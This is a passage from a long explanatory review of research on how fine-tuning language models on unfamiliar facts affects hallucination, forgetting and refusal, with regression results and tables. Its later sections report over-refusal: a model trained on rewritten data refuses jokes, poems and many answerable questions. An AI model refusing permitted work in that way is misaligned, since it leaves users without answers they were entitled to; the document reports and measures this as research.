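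Learning Known examples equal in number to a tenth of the dataset is associated with a gain in accuracy of about 0.7 percentage points, and learning the same number of Unknown examples is associated with a loss of about 0.8. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86).

A half-Unknown dataset shows how it works. Early stopping requires an assumption, since the paper describes the learned shares there only as most of the Known examples and a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Assume that the model has learned 80% of the Known examples and 10% of the Unknown examples. As fractions of the whole dataset these are 0.40 and 0.05, so the formula gives

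36.9 + 7.3 × 0.40 − 8.3 × 0.05 = 39.4

At convergence no assumption is necessary, because the model has learned everything and both fractions are 0.50:

36.9 + 7.3 × 0.50 − 8.3 × 0.50 = 36.4

The observed accuracies were 43.0 and 38.8. The formula correctly predicts a fall, but of 3.0 points rather than the observed 4.2, and both of its estimates are too low. Different assumptions about early stopping can't raise the estimate to 43.0, because even if the model had learned every Known example and no Unknown ones, the formula would give only about 40.6.

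Gekhman and colleagues trained two other models that can be checked against the formula. One used the natural mix of categories in EntityQuestions, about 36% Unknown, and scored 41.8% at convergence, where the formula gives 38.6%. The other used only Unknown examples and scored 25.8%, where the formula gives 28.6%. The formula is too low for the moderate mixture and too high for the extreme one, which suggests that the penalty grows somewhat faster than linearly as the Unknown share rises. A single line fitted to all epochs and mixtures cannot capture all of this, so its coefficients are best read as averages, not as a forecast for a particular dataset.

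A regression also can't establish cause. The number of Unknown examples learned rises with every epoch, so it could be a proxy for anything else that changes over a long training run. The comparison with the Known-only models rules out the most obvious alternative.

On the seven reserved relations the fitted formula was

Accuracy = 36.2 + 3.2 × (Known examples learned ÷ 6,142) − 3.0 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ 6,142)

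with an R² of 0.95. Learning where obscure towns are located therefore made the model slightly worse at naming founders, a type of question absent from its training data. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning a behaviour, namely producing answers without a basis in what it knows. This matches the prediction that a habit of guessing should carry over to unrelated questions.

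The size of the effect makes the conclusion less secure. For a model that has learned an entirely Unknown dataset, the formulas imply a loss of 8.3 points on the trained relations and 3.0 on the reserved ones. A general habit of guessing might be expected to hurt both about equally. Disturbance among similar stored facts would hurt questions that resemble the training data more, although some could still reach other relations, since all of the questions involve people, places and works. But the benefit of Known examples shrank by a similar factor, from 7.3 on the trained relations to 3.2 on the reserved ones. The reserved questions may respond less to any training of this kind, so the regression does not decide between the two explanations.

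### What each category of example teaches

The experiments so far treated all Known examples alike. Gekhman and colleagues then trained separate models, each on 6,142 examples from a single category, and broke down each model's test accuracy by category. They included the natural mix for reference. The table gives the accuracy in per cent at early stopping and then at convergence.

| Fine-tuning set | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions | WeaklyKnown questions | Unknown questions |
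|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 2.5 |

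Before fine-tuning, the base model's greedy answers to the HighlyKnown questions were correct under all ten prompts. The model fine-tuned only on Unknown examples still answered 95.6% of these questions correctly at early stopping, so examples whose facts it didn't know had taught it the answer format well enough. By convergence, after 50 epochs, its accuracy had fallen to 55.8% and its error rate had risen tenfold.

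Accuracy on WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions rose over the same period, from 6.5% to 12.2% and from 0.6% to 3.2%. This doesn't show that the model learned those facts, because none of them were in its training data. By definition, the base model's greedy answers to these questions were always wrong, so any change to the answers could only raise accuracy. On HighlyKnown questions, any change could only lower it. The early-stopping scores act as a control for this, because fine-tuning had already changed the model by then but had lowered its HighlyKnown accuracy by only a few points.

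Overall accuracy understates the loss of known facts by about two points in this case, because gains in some categories offset part of the losses in others. When each category is weighted by its share of EntityQuestions, the Unknown-only model lost about 9.6 points of total accuracy on HighlyKnown questions and 3.7 on MaybeKnown ones, and gained about 1.9 on the other two categories. The net loss is 11.4 points, close to the observed 11.7 (the test set's shares may not match the dataset's exactly).

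In the natural mix, about a third of the examples were Unknown, and by convergence accuracy had fallen by only 2.5 points on HighlyKnown questions and 5.9 points on MaybeKnown questions. A developer with ordinary question-answering data would see a far smaller drop than the one caused by training only on Unknown examples, and the facts most at risk would be those the model already recalled unreliably.

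WeaklyKnown examples also did harm, though less than Unknown ones. A model trained only on WeaklyKnown examples lost 21.5 points on HighlyKnown questions between early stopping and convergence. This would be expected if the model had guessed many of the WeaklyKnown answers by luck, as the McGrew example suggests, because those facts would also be new to it.

The model trained on MaybeKnown facts scored 43.6% overall at early stopping, compared with 40.5% for the one trained on HighlyKnown facts. About three quarters of the difference came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% against 60.1%, and most of the rest came from WeaklyKnown ones. On HighlyKnown questions, the model trained on MaybeKnown facts was 0.3 points less accurate. A HighlyKnown example probably teaches little besides the format, because the model already assigns most of the probability to the right answer.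 With a MaybeKnown example, the right answer competes with a wrong one, such as Belmopan, and training pushes the model to prefer the right one. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that a model needs such examples to handle similar questions later. The model trained on the natural mix did about as well at early stopping (43.5%), so including some MaybeKnown examples appears to be enough, but it had fallen behind by convergence. A developer who kept only the facts a model knew perfectly would therefore remove useful training data along with the harmful data.

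### Stopping early, filtering and relabelling

The simplest remedy the experiment supports is to stop training when development accuracy peaks, which does not require knowing which facts are unfamiliar. By then the model has learned the answer format and most of the Known examples, and the Unknown ones have not yet reduced its accuracy much. It has not yet learned the new facts either, so early stopping does not help a developer who is fine-tuning to teach them. Gekhman and colleagues also pointed out that real fine-tuning data covers many tasks, each of which may have a different best stopping point, so the right epoch for factual questions may be too early for other tasks.

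Filtering means labelling the data with SliCK and deleting the Unknown examples. In the deletion experiment, the stopping point hardly mattered after filtering, because the Known-only models scored nearly the same at early stopping and after 50 epochs. However, filtering did not improve on early stopping. A developer who can pick the right epoch therefore gains little from it, while one who trains for a fixed number of steps gains more, but the labelling requires 170 answers per example. Exact match also doesn't work on paragraphs that contain a dozen claims, some familiar and some not. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, have since developed methods that check each claim in a long answer separately.

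Gekhman and colleagues also noted a drawback of deleting Unknown examples: a model may need questions it can't answer in order to learn to decline them. This led to the "I don't know" experiment mentioned earlier, on the half-Unknown dataset. At early stopping, the relabelled model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original targets answered every question and got 43.0% right. These two accuracies are not comparable because they refer to different sets of questions. As a share of all test questions, the relabelled model got about 36% right (0.587 × 0.618).

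| Model and stopping point | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Declined, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original targets, early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Original targets, convergence | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" targets, early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" targets, convergence | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At early stopping, relabelling removed 6.7 right answers and 34.6 wrong ones per 100 questions. If the two models would otherwise have given the same answers, about one in six of the relabelled model's refusals withheld an answer that the original model got right. The relabelled model scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the credit for a right one. Under the scoring that Kang and colleagues used, +2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, the original model averages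 −0.85 per question and the relabelled one about +0.05. Under the usual benchmark rule, one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, the relabelled model scores lower, 36 against 43 per 100 questions. This is an example of the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues later described.

The relabelled model also held up better under long training. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 61.8% at both stopping points, and it became only slightly more likely to decline to answer. The original model lost 4.2 points of accuracy over the same period. Gekhman and colleagues described the test as preliminary, and it covers one mixture of one dataset. It also doesn't show why the damage fell, because both explanations for the lost facts predict the improvement.

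### One model, short answers and an indirect measure

All of these results come from one model, PaLM 2-S, whose weights Google never released. Gekhman and colleagues said they did not know whether other models would behave the same way. They said they had not checked because each training run was long and every additional model would have required another 15 million answers for labelling. Kaplan and colleagues have since reproduced the setting on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and found the same pattern of late learning and late loss.

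The fine-tuning data consisted only of short factual questions. A typical chat model also trains on summaries, code and open-ended requests, and often on human preferences between pairs of answers. Gekhman and colleagues left out other tasks because those would have introduced new facts they could not count. They thought the findings might extend to training methods that learn from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, but did not test any. Their results don't show how much of the damage would remain if factual questions were a small part of a varied dataset.

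The experiment also defined learning narrowly, counting an Unknown example as learned once the model correctly answered the training question. No test reworded the question or asked it in reverse, so a model could pass by memorising a string. If that happened often, the model was losing usable facts and gaining facts it could state in only one form.

The experiment used test accuracy as a proxy for hallucination. The breakdown by category shows that nearly all of the fall in accuracy came from questions that the base model had answered correctly, which is good evidence that the fine-tuned models had mostly lost facts. The breakdown can't show whether they made up more answers to questions they had never been able to answer, which were the main subject of the original conjecture.

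## Removing unfamiliar facts from the training answers, 2024 to 2026

Instruction data, the examples that turn a base model into an assistant, rarely look like the one-fact questions of the 2024 experiment. A typical target answer is an explanation of a paragraph or more, and it may contain a dozen facts, ten of which the model already knows. Deleting the example to remove the two unfamiliar facts would also remove the ten familiar ones and a demonstration of how to follow the instruction. From 2024 on, several groups looked for ways to keep the example but control the facts in its answer. One method, knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, restricts answers to claims that the base model already knows.

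### Facts the model has seen but barely stored

Gekhman and colleagues separated facts a model could state from facts it couldn't. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found a similar effect among facts the model had already seen. They pre-trained a language model on invented facts, each made of a subject, a relation and an answer, with some subjects far more common than others. They then fine-tuned it to answer in a new question format. Fine-tuning on the most common facts gave about 10% better accuracy on held-out questions than fine-tuning on the rarest, even when the model could complete every fact in its original form. Longer pre-training narrowed the gap.

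Their explanation concerns attention. A model can answer "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" from what it has stored about Wallock, or it can name a common occupation such as actor. If it has stored little about Wallock, the word "occupation" predicts the answer better than the name does. For a transformer with one layer, Ghosal and colleagues proved that a training step changes the attention on the subject in proportion to

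s_rel − p_rel

where s_rel measures how strongly the stored information about the subject pushes the output toward the right answer, and p_rel measures the same for the question word. For a poorly stored fact the difference is negative, so attention moves from the name to the question word. Every question about occupations shares that word, so the model then pays less attention to the names in all of them. On this account the old facts stay in the weights and the fine-tuned model fails to use them.

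They tested this on Llama 2 and Mistral, two open models with seven billion weights each. They built two fine-tuning sets from questions about countries, sports and occupations, and every answer in both sets was "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One set asked about well-known subjects such as Chrysler, and the other asked about obscure ones such as Wallock. On test questions with other answers, accuracy was 44.5% after fine-tuning on the well-known set and 37.4% after fine-tuning on the obscure one. The gap was widest on less popular test subjects. Llama's attention to the subject's name was also lower after fine-tuning on the obscure set, as the theory predicted.

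On ordinary question sets, training on the more popular half of the data did at least as well as training on all of it. A random half did almost as well as the popular half, so a moderate number of well-known facts seems to offset the obscure ones. Ghosal and colleagues tuned the stopping point separately for each dataset, so overlong training doesn't explain the differences they found. A developer can therefore choose better examples by popularity alone, without sampling the model's answers, though popularity is only a rough guide to which facts a particular model has learned.

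They also suggested teaching obscure facts after popular ones. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, tried a similar order on Qwen 2, using the SliCK categories. They trained on MaybeKnown facts, sorted all the facts again, and trained on those that were now MaybeKnown, mixing in a fifth of the HighlyKnown facts at each epoch to limit forgetting. The first stage made some facts outside the training set easier to recall, and 3,618 of them moved from the two lowest categories to HighlyKnown. No fact made that jump when they sorted the facts twice using the base model. Moves up to MaybeKnown are much weaker evidence that training helped, since 6,821 facts made that move after training and 5,285 made it by chance.

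The second stage helped only slightly. Test accuracy rose from 29.9% before fine-tuning to 33.0% after one stage and 33.8% after two, and further rounds added nothing. Li and colleagues report that their method increased the knowledge acquired by 24%, but this figure compares the number of training facts that became HighlyKnown, about 19,300 after two stages and 15,500 after one. The number of weakly known and unknown facts barely fell, from 97,841 to 97,185. Ordering the data this way helps a model use facts it has partly learned but does very little to teach it unfamiliar ones.

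### Answers from the model itself

Another way to avoid unfamiliar facts is to let the base model write the training answers. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) began with a pilot study in which the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote biographies. According to FActScore, the claim-checking system that Kang and colleagues also used, 39.1% of the claims were true. The share rose to 55.4% when the model had retrieved documents in its input. Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of biographies. The copy trained on the biographies written with retrieval scored 35.7%, and the copy trained on the less accurate biographies written without it scored 37.9%.

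That difference is small, but preference training produced a much larger one. Lin and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The share of true claims fell to 23.5% when they preferred the retrieval-based biographies to the model's own. It rose to 41.6% when both the preferred and the rejected biographies came from the model and FActScore was used to pick the better ones. The fall fits Gekhman and colleagues' suspicion that preference training would do similar harm.

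The full FLAME method uses a model to sort 3,200 instructions by whether they need a factual answer. For each one that does, the base model writes ten answers, guided by five similar examples, and these replace the human answer. The other instructions, such as requests for a story, keep the human answer. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the share of true claims in biographies written by the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 from 44.7% to 49.5%, mostly by cutting false claims from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography. On FAVA, a broader set of 141 knowledge-heavy instructions, the share was almost unchanged (54.4% and 54.2%). Before fine-tuning, the base model prompted with examples had scored 53.1% on biographies, so FLAME recovered only about half of what ordinary fine-tuning had lost.

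Meta's developers followed a related principle for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which cites the Gekhman experiment, training after pre-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" and should not add knowledge. The developers took passages from the pre-training data, had Llama 3 write a factual question about each, and sampled several answers. They then used Llama 3 to check whether each answer agreed with the passage and whether it was informative. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, they added a refusal to the training data. Because the passages came from the pre-training data, this method finds facts that the model was trained on but failed to store or recall. It works on short questions and does not remove unfamiliar claims from long human-written answers.

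### Checking an answer claim by claim

In August 2026, Becker and colleagues, at the language-technology company AppTek and RWTH Aachen University, compared several ways of removing such claims under the same training conditions. Their data were 3,468 opening exchanges from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They split each answer into atomic claims, single statements that a checker can judge separately. For a prompt P and an answer R, C(R | P) is the set of claims that the model has to supply from its own knowledge. Anything already stated in the prompt doesn't count. Unstated knowledge does, so a request for a haiku also requires the model to know that a haiku has three lines. If K(M) is the set of claims that the base model M knows, an example is knowledge-aligned when

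C(R | P) ⊆ K(M)

A single unknown claim among 20 breaks this condition, so the aim is to build a new answer R* that satisfies it. Each method has to estimate K(M), because nobody can observe it directly.

FLAME is based on the assumption that the model knows whatever it writes. UNIT, a filter from *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025), instead measures the model's confidence in each claim in the human answer by the probability the model assigns to it, given the context, and deletes claims below a threshold. This takes little compute, but the probability also depends on a claim's wording and position. Another version of UNIT keeps every claim and trains the model to state its uncertainty after the answer. That version had no statistically significant effect on helpfulness or truthfulness.

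*PRISM* (2026) describes two other methods that act during fine-tuning. NOVA filters instruction data by how familiar it is to the model, and SEAL changes the training objective so that the model can reject a target that conflicts with its knowledge.

Becker and colleagues added two methods of their own. Evidence Rewrite starts, like FLAME, from an answer by the base model, which it asks to expand the answer with more facts. It checks every claim against Wikipedia, and a stronger model writes a new answer from the claims that pass. Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and tests whether the base model can recall each claim in it. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, turns the claim into five questions, and the base model answers each of them twice. GPT-5 mini then judges whether each answer entails the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. With the default setting, which they write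 as 2/1/2/1, a claim counts as known if

1. at least two of the five questions receive at least one answer that entails it, and
2. at most two of the five questions receive at least one answer that contradicts it.

One claim in the data is "Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596." Qwen 3 4B, the four-billion-weight base model in most of the experiments, answered five questions about this claim twice each. Seven answers entailed the claim, and three, each to a different question, contradicted it by naming Lwów, Kraków and Lublin. All five questions therefore had at least one entailing answer, and three had a contradicting answer. Recall Rewrite requires at least two entailing questions and allows at most two contradicting ones, so it classified the claim as unknown and removed it.

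This was a mistake, because the claim added only the year to that answer, and the model got the year right nine times out of ten. All five questions had also asked for the city. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed even though only four answers entailed it, because none contradicted it.

The test works better when the model consistently gives a different answer. One human answer said dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten replies from Qwen gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Recall Rewrite deleted the sentence, although it was true, and kept the rest of the answer. If too little remains after the deletions, the rewriting model replaces the answer with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

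Qwen recalled 79.4% of the claims in the dataset that required knowledge. Recall Rewrite removed 8,199 claims and turned 302 answers into refusals. The median rewritten answer kept 97% of the original's characters.

### What the gain consists of

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on each version of the data and tested the resulting models on two sets of 500 requests. The WildHalu set covers a wide range of subjects, half of which have no Wikipedia page, and the other set contains requests for biographies. An automated checker labelled claims as supported or unsupported, and the researchers excluded any it could not settle. The unsupported counts below are calculated from the number of supported claims and the percentage supported.

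| Test and training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims, about | Share supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHalu: original answers | 2 | 8,059 | 2,460 | 76.6% | 74.4 |
| WildHalu: FLAME | 6 | 7,882 | 2,920 | 73.0% | 74.4 |
| WildHalu: UNIT filter | 0 | 8,111 | 1,880 | 81.2% | 79.4 |
| WildHalu: Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 1,950 | 80.1% | 78.3 |
| WildHalu: Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 1,160 | 84.2% | 84.1 |
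| Biographies: original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| Biographies: FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,830 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Biographies: UNIT filter | 3 | 5,043 | 6,140 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Biographies: Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Biographies: Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims by about 53% and supported ones by about 24%. On biographies, it cut unsupported claims by about 78% and supported ones by about 49%. The UNIT filter removed fewer unsupported claims, about a quarter on WildHalu and a third on biographies, but kept nearly all the supported ones.

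Results look better in the FActScore column because FActScore averages the share of supported claims over all requests and counts a refusal as fully supported. Recall Rewrite's 76.4 on biographies includes 252 refusals scored at 100 each, and the biographies it did write average about 52. If refusals scored zero, Recall Rewrite would average about 26 on biographies, against 33 for the model trained on the original answers, and about 73 against 74 on WildHalu. Neither way of scoring refusals is obviously right. A user who would act on a false biography is better off with a refusal, but scoring the refusal as a perfect answer doesn't account for the missing biography.

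Most of the refusals were sensible. The Recall Rewrite model declined to write biographies of 252 people. The ordinary model wrote biographies of 248 of them, and in 224 of those fewer than 40% of the claims were true. The ordinary model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show. The refusals on WildHalu were less often sensible. Eight of the 55 concerned subjects that the ordinary model described mostly correctly, including the blood-thinning drug Lovenox, about which it made 21 claims, all supported.

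Comparing only the requests that both models answered removes the effect of refusing hard ones. On WildHalu, supported claims fell from 17.1 to 13.8 per answer and unsupported claims from 4.5 to 2.6, so the supported share rose from about 79% to 84%. On biographies, the share rose from about 49% to 56%. Recall Rewrite therefore also made the answers more accurate, mainly by shortening them. Based on these averages, shorter and more accurate answers account for about two thirds of the drop in unsupported claims on WildHalu but only about a quarter on biographies, where refusals account for the rest.

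Besides leaving things out, the Recall Rewrite model, which was trained on rewritten data, sometimes gave a correct answer where the ordinary model gave a false one. Asked about Monocle3, the ordinary model described a brain implant for Parkinson's disease, while the Recall Rewrite model correctly described software for analysing genetic data from single cells. In other cases the Recall Rewrite model did worse. Asked about the Pokémon character Glaceon, it invented wings and a tail and made 15 false claims, against four from the ordinary model.

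On biographies, much of Recall Rewrite's advantage came from the refusal examples in its training data. In a separate experiment, Becker and colleagues cut the number of refusals in that data from 302 to 100. The model's refusals on biographies fell from 252 to 66, and the supported share of its claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. That share is slightly below that of the UNIT filter's model, which also gave 5,043 supported claims compared with Recall Rewrite's 2,989.

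Recall Rewrite also worked on OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, though less strongly. On WildHalu, the share of claims that were supported rose from 77.9% to 82.7%, while refusals rose from 6 to 40 and the number of supported claims fell by 14%. On biographies, the share rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, while refusals rose from 3 to 120 and the number of supported claims fell by 30%. The institute's finished version of OLMo, which also went through preference training and reinforcement learning, did worse than Recall Rewrite on WildHalu (78.5%) but better on biographies, where 51.8% of its claims were supported and it gave 4,860 supported claims to Recall Rewrite's 3,730. Alibaba's finished Qwen 3 4B beat Recall Rewrite on both tests, and on biographies it refused about as often while giving more than twice as many supported claims. The comparisons are not controlled, because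 the finished models trained on much more data, but they show that a small model can refuse often and still give many more supported claims.

### Refusing the wrong questions

UnknownBench tests refusals directly with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Becker and colleagues report precision, the share of refusals that were for unanswerable questions, and recall, the share of unanswerable questions the model refused. Together these give the share of answerable questions each model wrongly refused. The table compares the model trained on the original answers with the one trained on Recall Rewrite data.

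| Kind of unanswerable question | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Real question with a noun replaced by an invented one | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

Recall Rewrite had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on all three sets. But on the third set, its model refused nearly half the questions it should have answered. Overall accuracy rose on two sets, by 3.8 and 2.6 points, and fell by 1.8 points on the set with false premises.

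General ability changed little. The average score on four tests, covering coding, school mathematics, following instructions and common misconceptions, fell from 69.8 to 68.9. The largest drop, 3.2 points, was on following instructions and was entirely due to refusals. The model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing that require little factual knowledge. It learned this from the training data, where the rewriting model had replaced answers to requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!" with refusals. Seven of the 302 refusals in that data replaced answers from which the rewriting model had removed no claims, including a correct answer to a simple logic puzzle about pizza. Allowing a refusal only when a claim has been removed would fix those seven, but 114 of the refusals followed the removal of a quarter or less of the claims that required knowledge.

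### Changing only the share of known claims

The methods above differ in several ways, so their results can't show that the unfamiliar claims caused the errors. Becker and colleagues therefore trained three models on the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The training sets differed only in which claims the researchers kept in the ordinary answers. Of the kept claims that required knowledge, all were familiar to Qwen in one set, half in another and none in the third.

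| Known share of claims in the training answers | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: share supported | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 84.7% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 45 | 78.7% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 22 | 79.0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models saw the same refusals in training, yet one refused 214 biographies and another refused four. This suggests that a model learns when to refuse from the contrast between refusals and answers. The refusals mark the limit of the model's knowledge if the answers contain only known claims, but nothing in the data marks that limit if the answers are also full of unfamiliar ones. Kang and colleagues had found the same on short questions.

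Nearly all the harm came from reducing the share of known claims from 100% to 50%, and reducing it from 50% to 0% added almost none. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, the harm kept growing with the share of Unknown examples. But that experiment measured facts the model had lost after 50 epochs, whereas Becker and colleagues trained for five, probably too few to memorise many claims. Their experiment therefore supports the conjecture that unfamiliar answers teach guessing, but provides little evidence about why models lose facts they had. Answer length also varied, from an average of 16.5 claims in the fully known version to 12.6 in the fully unknown one, and the result comes from one model and one dataset.

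### Why the model's own answers did not help

In this comparison, training on FLAME's answers lowered the share of supported claims on both tests, even though those answers should have been the most familiar to the model. A base model with four billion weights gets many facts wrong, and FLAME trains on its errors as well as its correct statements. Evidence Rewrite starts from the same kind of answer but removes claims that fail a check, and its share on WildHalu was 80.1%, compared with 73.0% for FLAME. This suggests that false claims were the main problem, although Evidence Rewrite also differs in asking the model for longer answers.

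Another possible reason is that each training step pushes the model from its current predictions toward the target. If the target is a sample from those same predictions, the pushes roughly cancel out on average, so training does little to reduce guessing. Replacing the human answers also discards claims that the model knew but did not include in its own answers.

The results from FLAME and from Becker and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. The original FLAME result came from a model with 70 billion weights, which presumably knew more, and used ten sampled answers per prompt, whereas Becker and colleagues sampled one. Even so, FLAME improved biographies but left the FAVA score unchanged. In the pilot with the seven-billion-weight model, training on its own biographies slightly lowered their accuracy, from 39.1% to 37.9%.

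### Partly known facts and the cost of probing

Recall Rewrite classifies every claim as known or unknown, but many claims fall in between. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and every wrong answer contradicts the claim. A question then counts as contradicting unless both its answers are right, which has probability p². The claim passes if at least three of the five questions have two right answers. This happens about 95% of the time at p = 0.9, 48% at 0.7, and 10% at 0.5. If the wrong answers are vague and merely count as unrelated, only the first condition matters, and a claim that the model gets right 30% of the time passes in about 82% of cases. The filter is therefore stricter when the model's wrong answers contradict the claim than when they are vague.

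Recall Rewrite would remove many MaybeKnown facts, on which a model's answers vary, although these were the most useful category of training example in the 2024 experiment. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that real models have partial knowledge and that a finer treatment might work better. They tried looser and stricter thresholds, but these mostly traded the number of supported claims against accuracy. With the number of refusals in the training data held at 100, requiring only one entailing question raised the number of supported claims on WildHalu from 6,006 to 6,603 and lowered their share from 82.8% to 80.9%. Allowing no contradictions lowered the number to 5,312 and raised the share to 84.3%.

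Probing the whole dataset with GPT-5 mini cost $43.98, or about 1.3 cents per example, and $27.64 of that went to writing the questions. A million examples would cost about $12,700 at the same rate, plus the computing needed to sample some 115 million answers from the base model. The claims and questions don't depend on the base model, so a developer who switches models could reuse them and repeat only the answering, judging and rewriting, for about a third of the price. Becker and colleagues still consider Recall Rewrite more useful for diagnosing where training answers exceed a model's knowledge than for preparing a full-sized instruction set.

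## How newly learned facts spread into unrelated answers, as found in 2025

Developers who want to teach a model new facts can't leave unfamiliar facts out of the training answers, so they need to know which old answers the new facts will damage. In the 2024 experiment, accuracy fell more on the types of question used in training than on the reserved types, but Gekhman and colleagues could only estimate which facts PaLM 2-S had known beforehand. Three studies in 2025 followed the damage more closely. Two of them used invented people, so the researchers knew which facts were new. The third trained models on one strange text at a time and then looked for its key word in answers to other questions.

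### New people and old biographies

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small language models from scratch on only biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, place of birth, university, major, employer and current city. The values came from fixed lists, such as 200 universities and 800 cities. A program wrote each biography by filling in one of 25 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffling the sentences. In the standard run, a model with 44 million weights trained for 16,000 steps on biographies of 64,000 people. For each person, the researchers held out five templates per attribute for testing, so the model couldn't do well by reciting sentences it had seen.

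Every template puts the name and the kind of attribute before the value, so the loss on the value measures whether the model has learned the fact. A model that had learned the list of universities but nothing about individuals would give each university a probability of 0.005, for a loss of about 5.3. Across all six attributes, such a model's loss would average about 6.8, which Zucchet and colleagues call the no-knowledge baseline. A loss below this baseline means the model has learned something about particular people, while a loss above it means the model gives high probability to wrong values.

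Learning went through three phases. The model first learned the lists very quickly, which brought its loss to the baseline. The loss then stayed there, with accuracy near zero, for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The model began to connect names with details only after this plateau. During the plateau, the attention layers were learning to look back at the person's name when predicting a value. To test whether this caused the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model from scratch with the attention patterns of one that had already finished the plateau. The plateau disappeared. Patterns from very early in training worked worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the model was then attending to the kind of attribute rather than to the name.

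The model began giving confident wrong answers as soon as it began to learn right ones. Zucchet and colleagues tested it throughout training on 16,000 people who were never in the training data. Shortly after the plateau, the loss on these unseen people rose above the baseline. For example, if the model gives one wrong university a probability of 0.6 and spreads the other 0.4 over the remaining 199, the right one gets about 0.002. The loss is then about 6.2, compared with 5.3 if the model treated all 200 as equally likely. These models had never seen an annotator's answer, so fine-tuning can't be the only source of guessing, as Kalai and colleagues also argued. However, the model was less confident about unseen people than about those in its training data, so its probabilities still gave some indication of which answers it knew.

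The researchers then fine-tuned the finished model on biographies of 1,000 to 16,000 new people. In the first few hundred steps, its loss on the original 64,000 people rose steeply toward the no-knowledge baseline, while it learned almost nothing about the new ones. The forgetting was worse with more new people. The model kept some old knowledge, since its accuracy on the original people stayed above zero, and it eventually learned the new people with longer training. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data, a method called replay, helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial forgetting.

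Fine-tuning on people the model had already seen in pre-training did not cause this harm. Zucchet and colleagues pre-trained a model on 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model learned those 8,000 well and got about half the attributes of the other 120,000 right. Fine-tuning on the 120,000 raised that to nearly 70%, without a rapid collapse in performance. The harm therefore came from the people being new to the model, not from fine-tuning itself. This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that long training on Known facts was nearly harmless.

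PaLM 2-S lost its old answers late, while it was memorising the Unknown ones, whereas here the model got worse at recalling the old biographies before it had learned the new ones. One likely reason is that PaLM 2-S first had to learn an answer format, which improved its accuracy. Here the new biographies looked exactly like the old ones, so the quickest way to lower the loss was for the model to become less confident about the new people. Their names came from the same lists as everyone else's, and a model that becomes less sure about one unusual combination of names probably becomes less sure about similar combinations as well.

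These models had also learned only about the people. A large model stores facts about towns in the same weights as code, recipes and much else, and Zucchet and colleagues suggest testing how unrelated topics affect the early collapse. They did train one model on successive groups of new people. It learned later groups more easily than earlier ones, until its learning rate became too low, but it forgot much faster than it learned.

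### Vermilion sand

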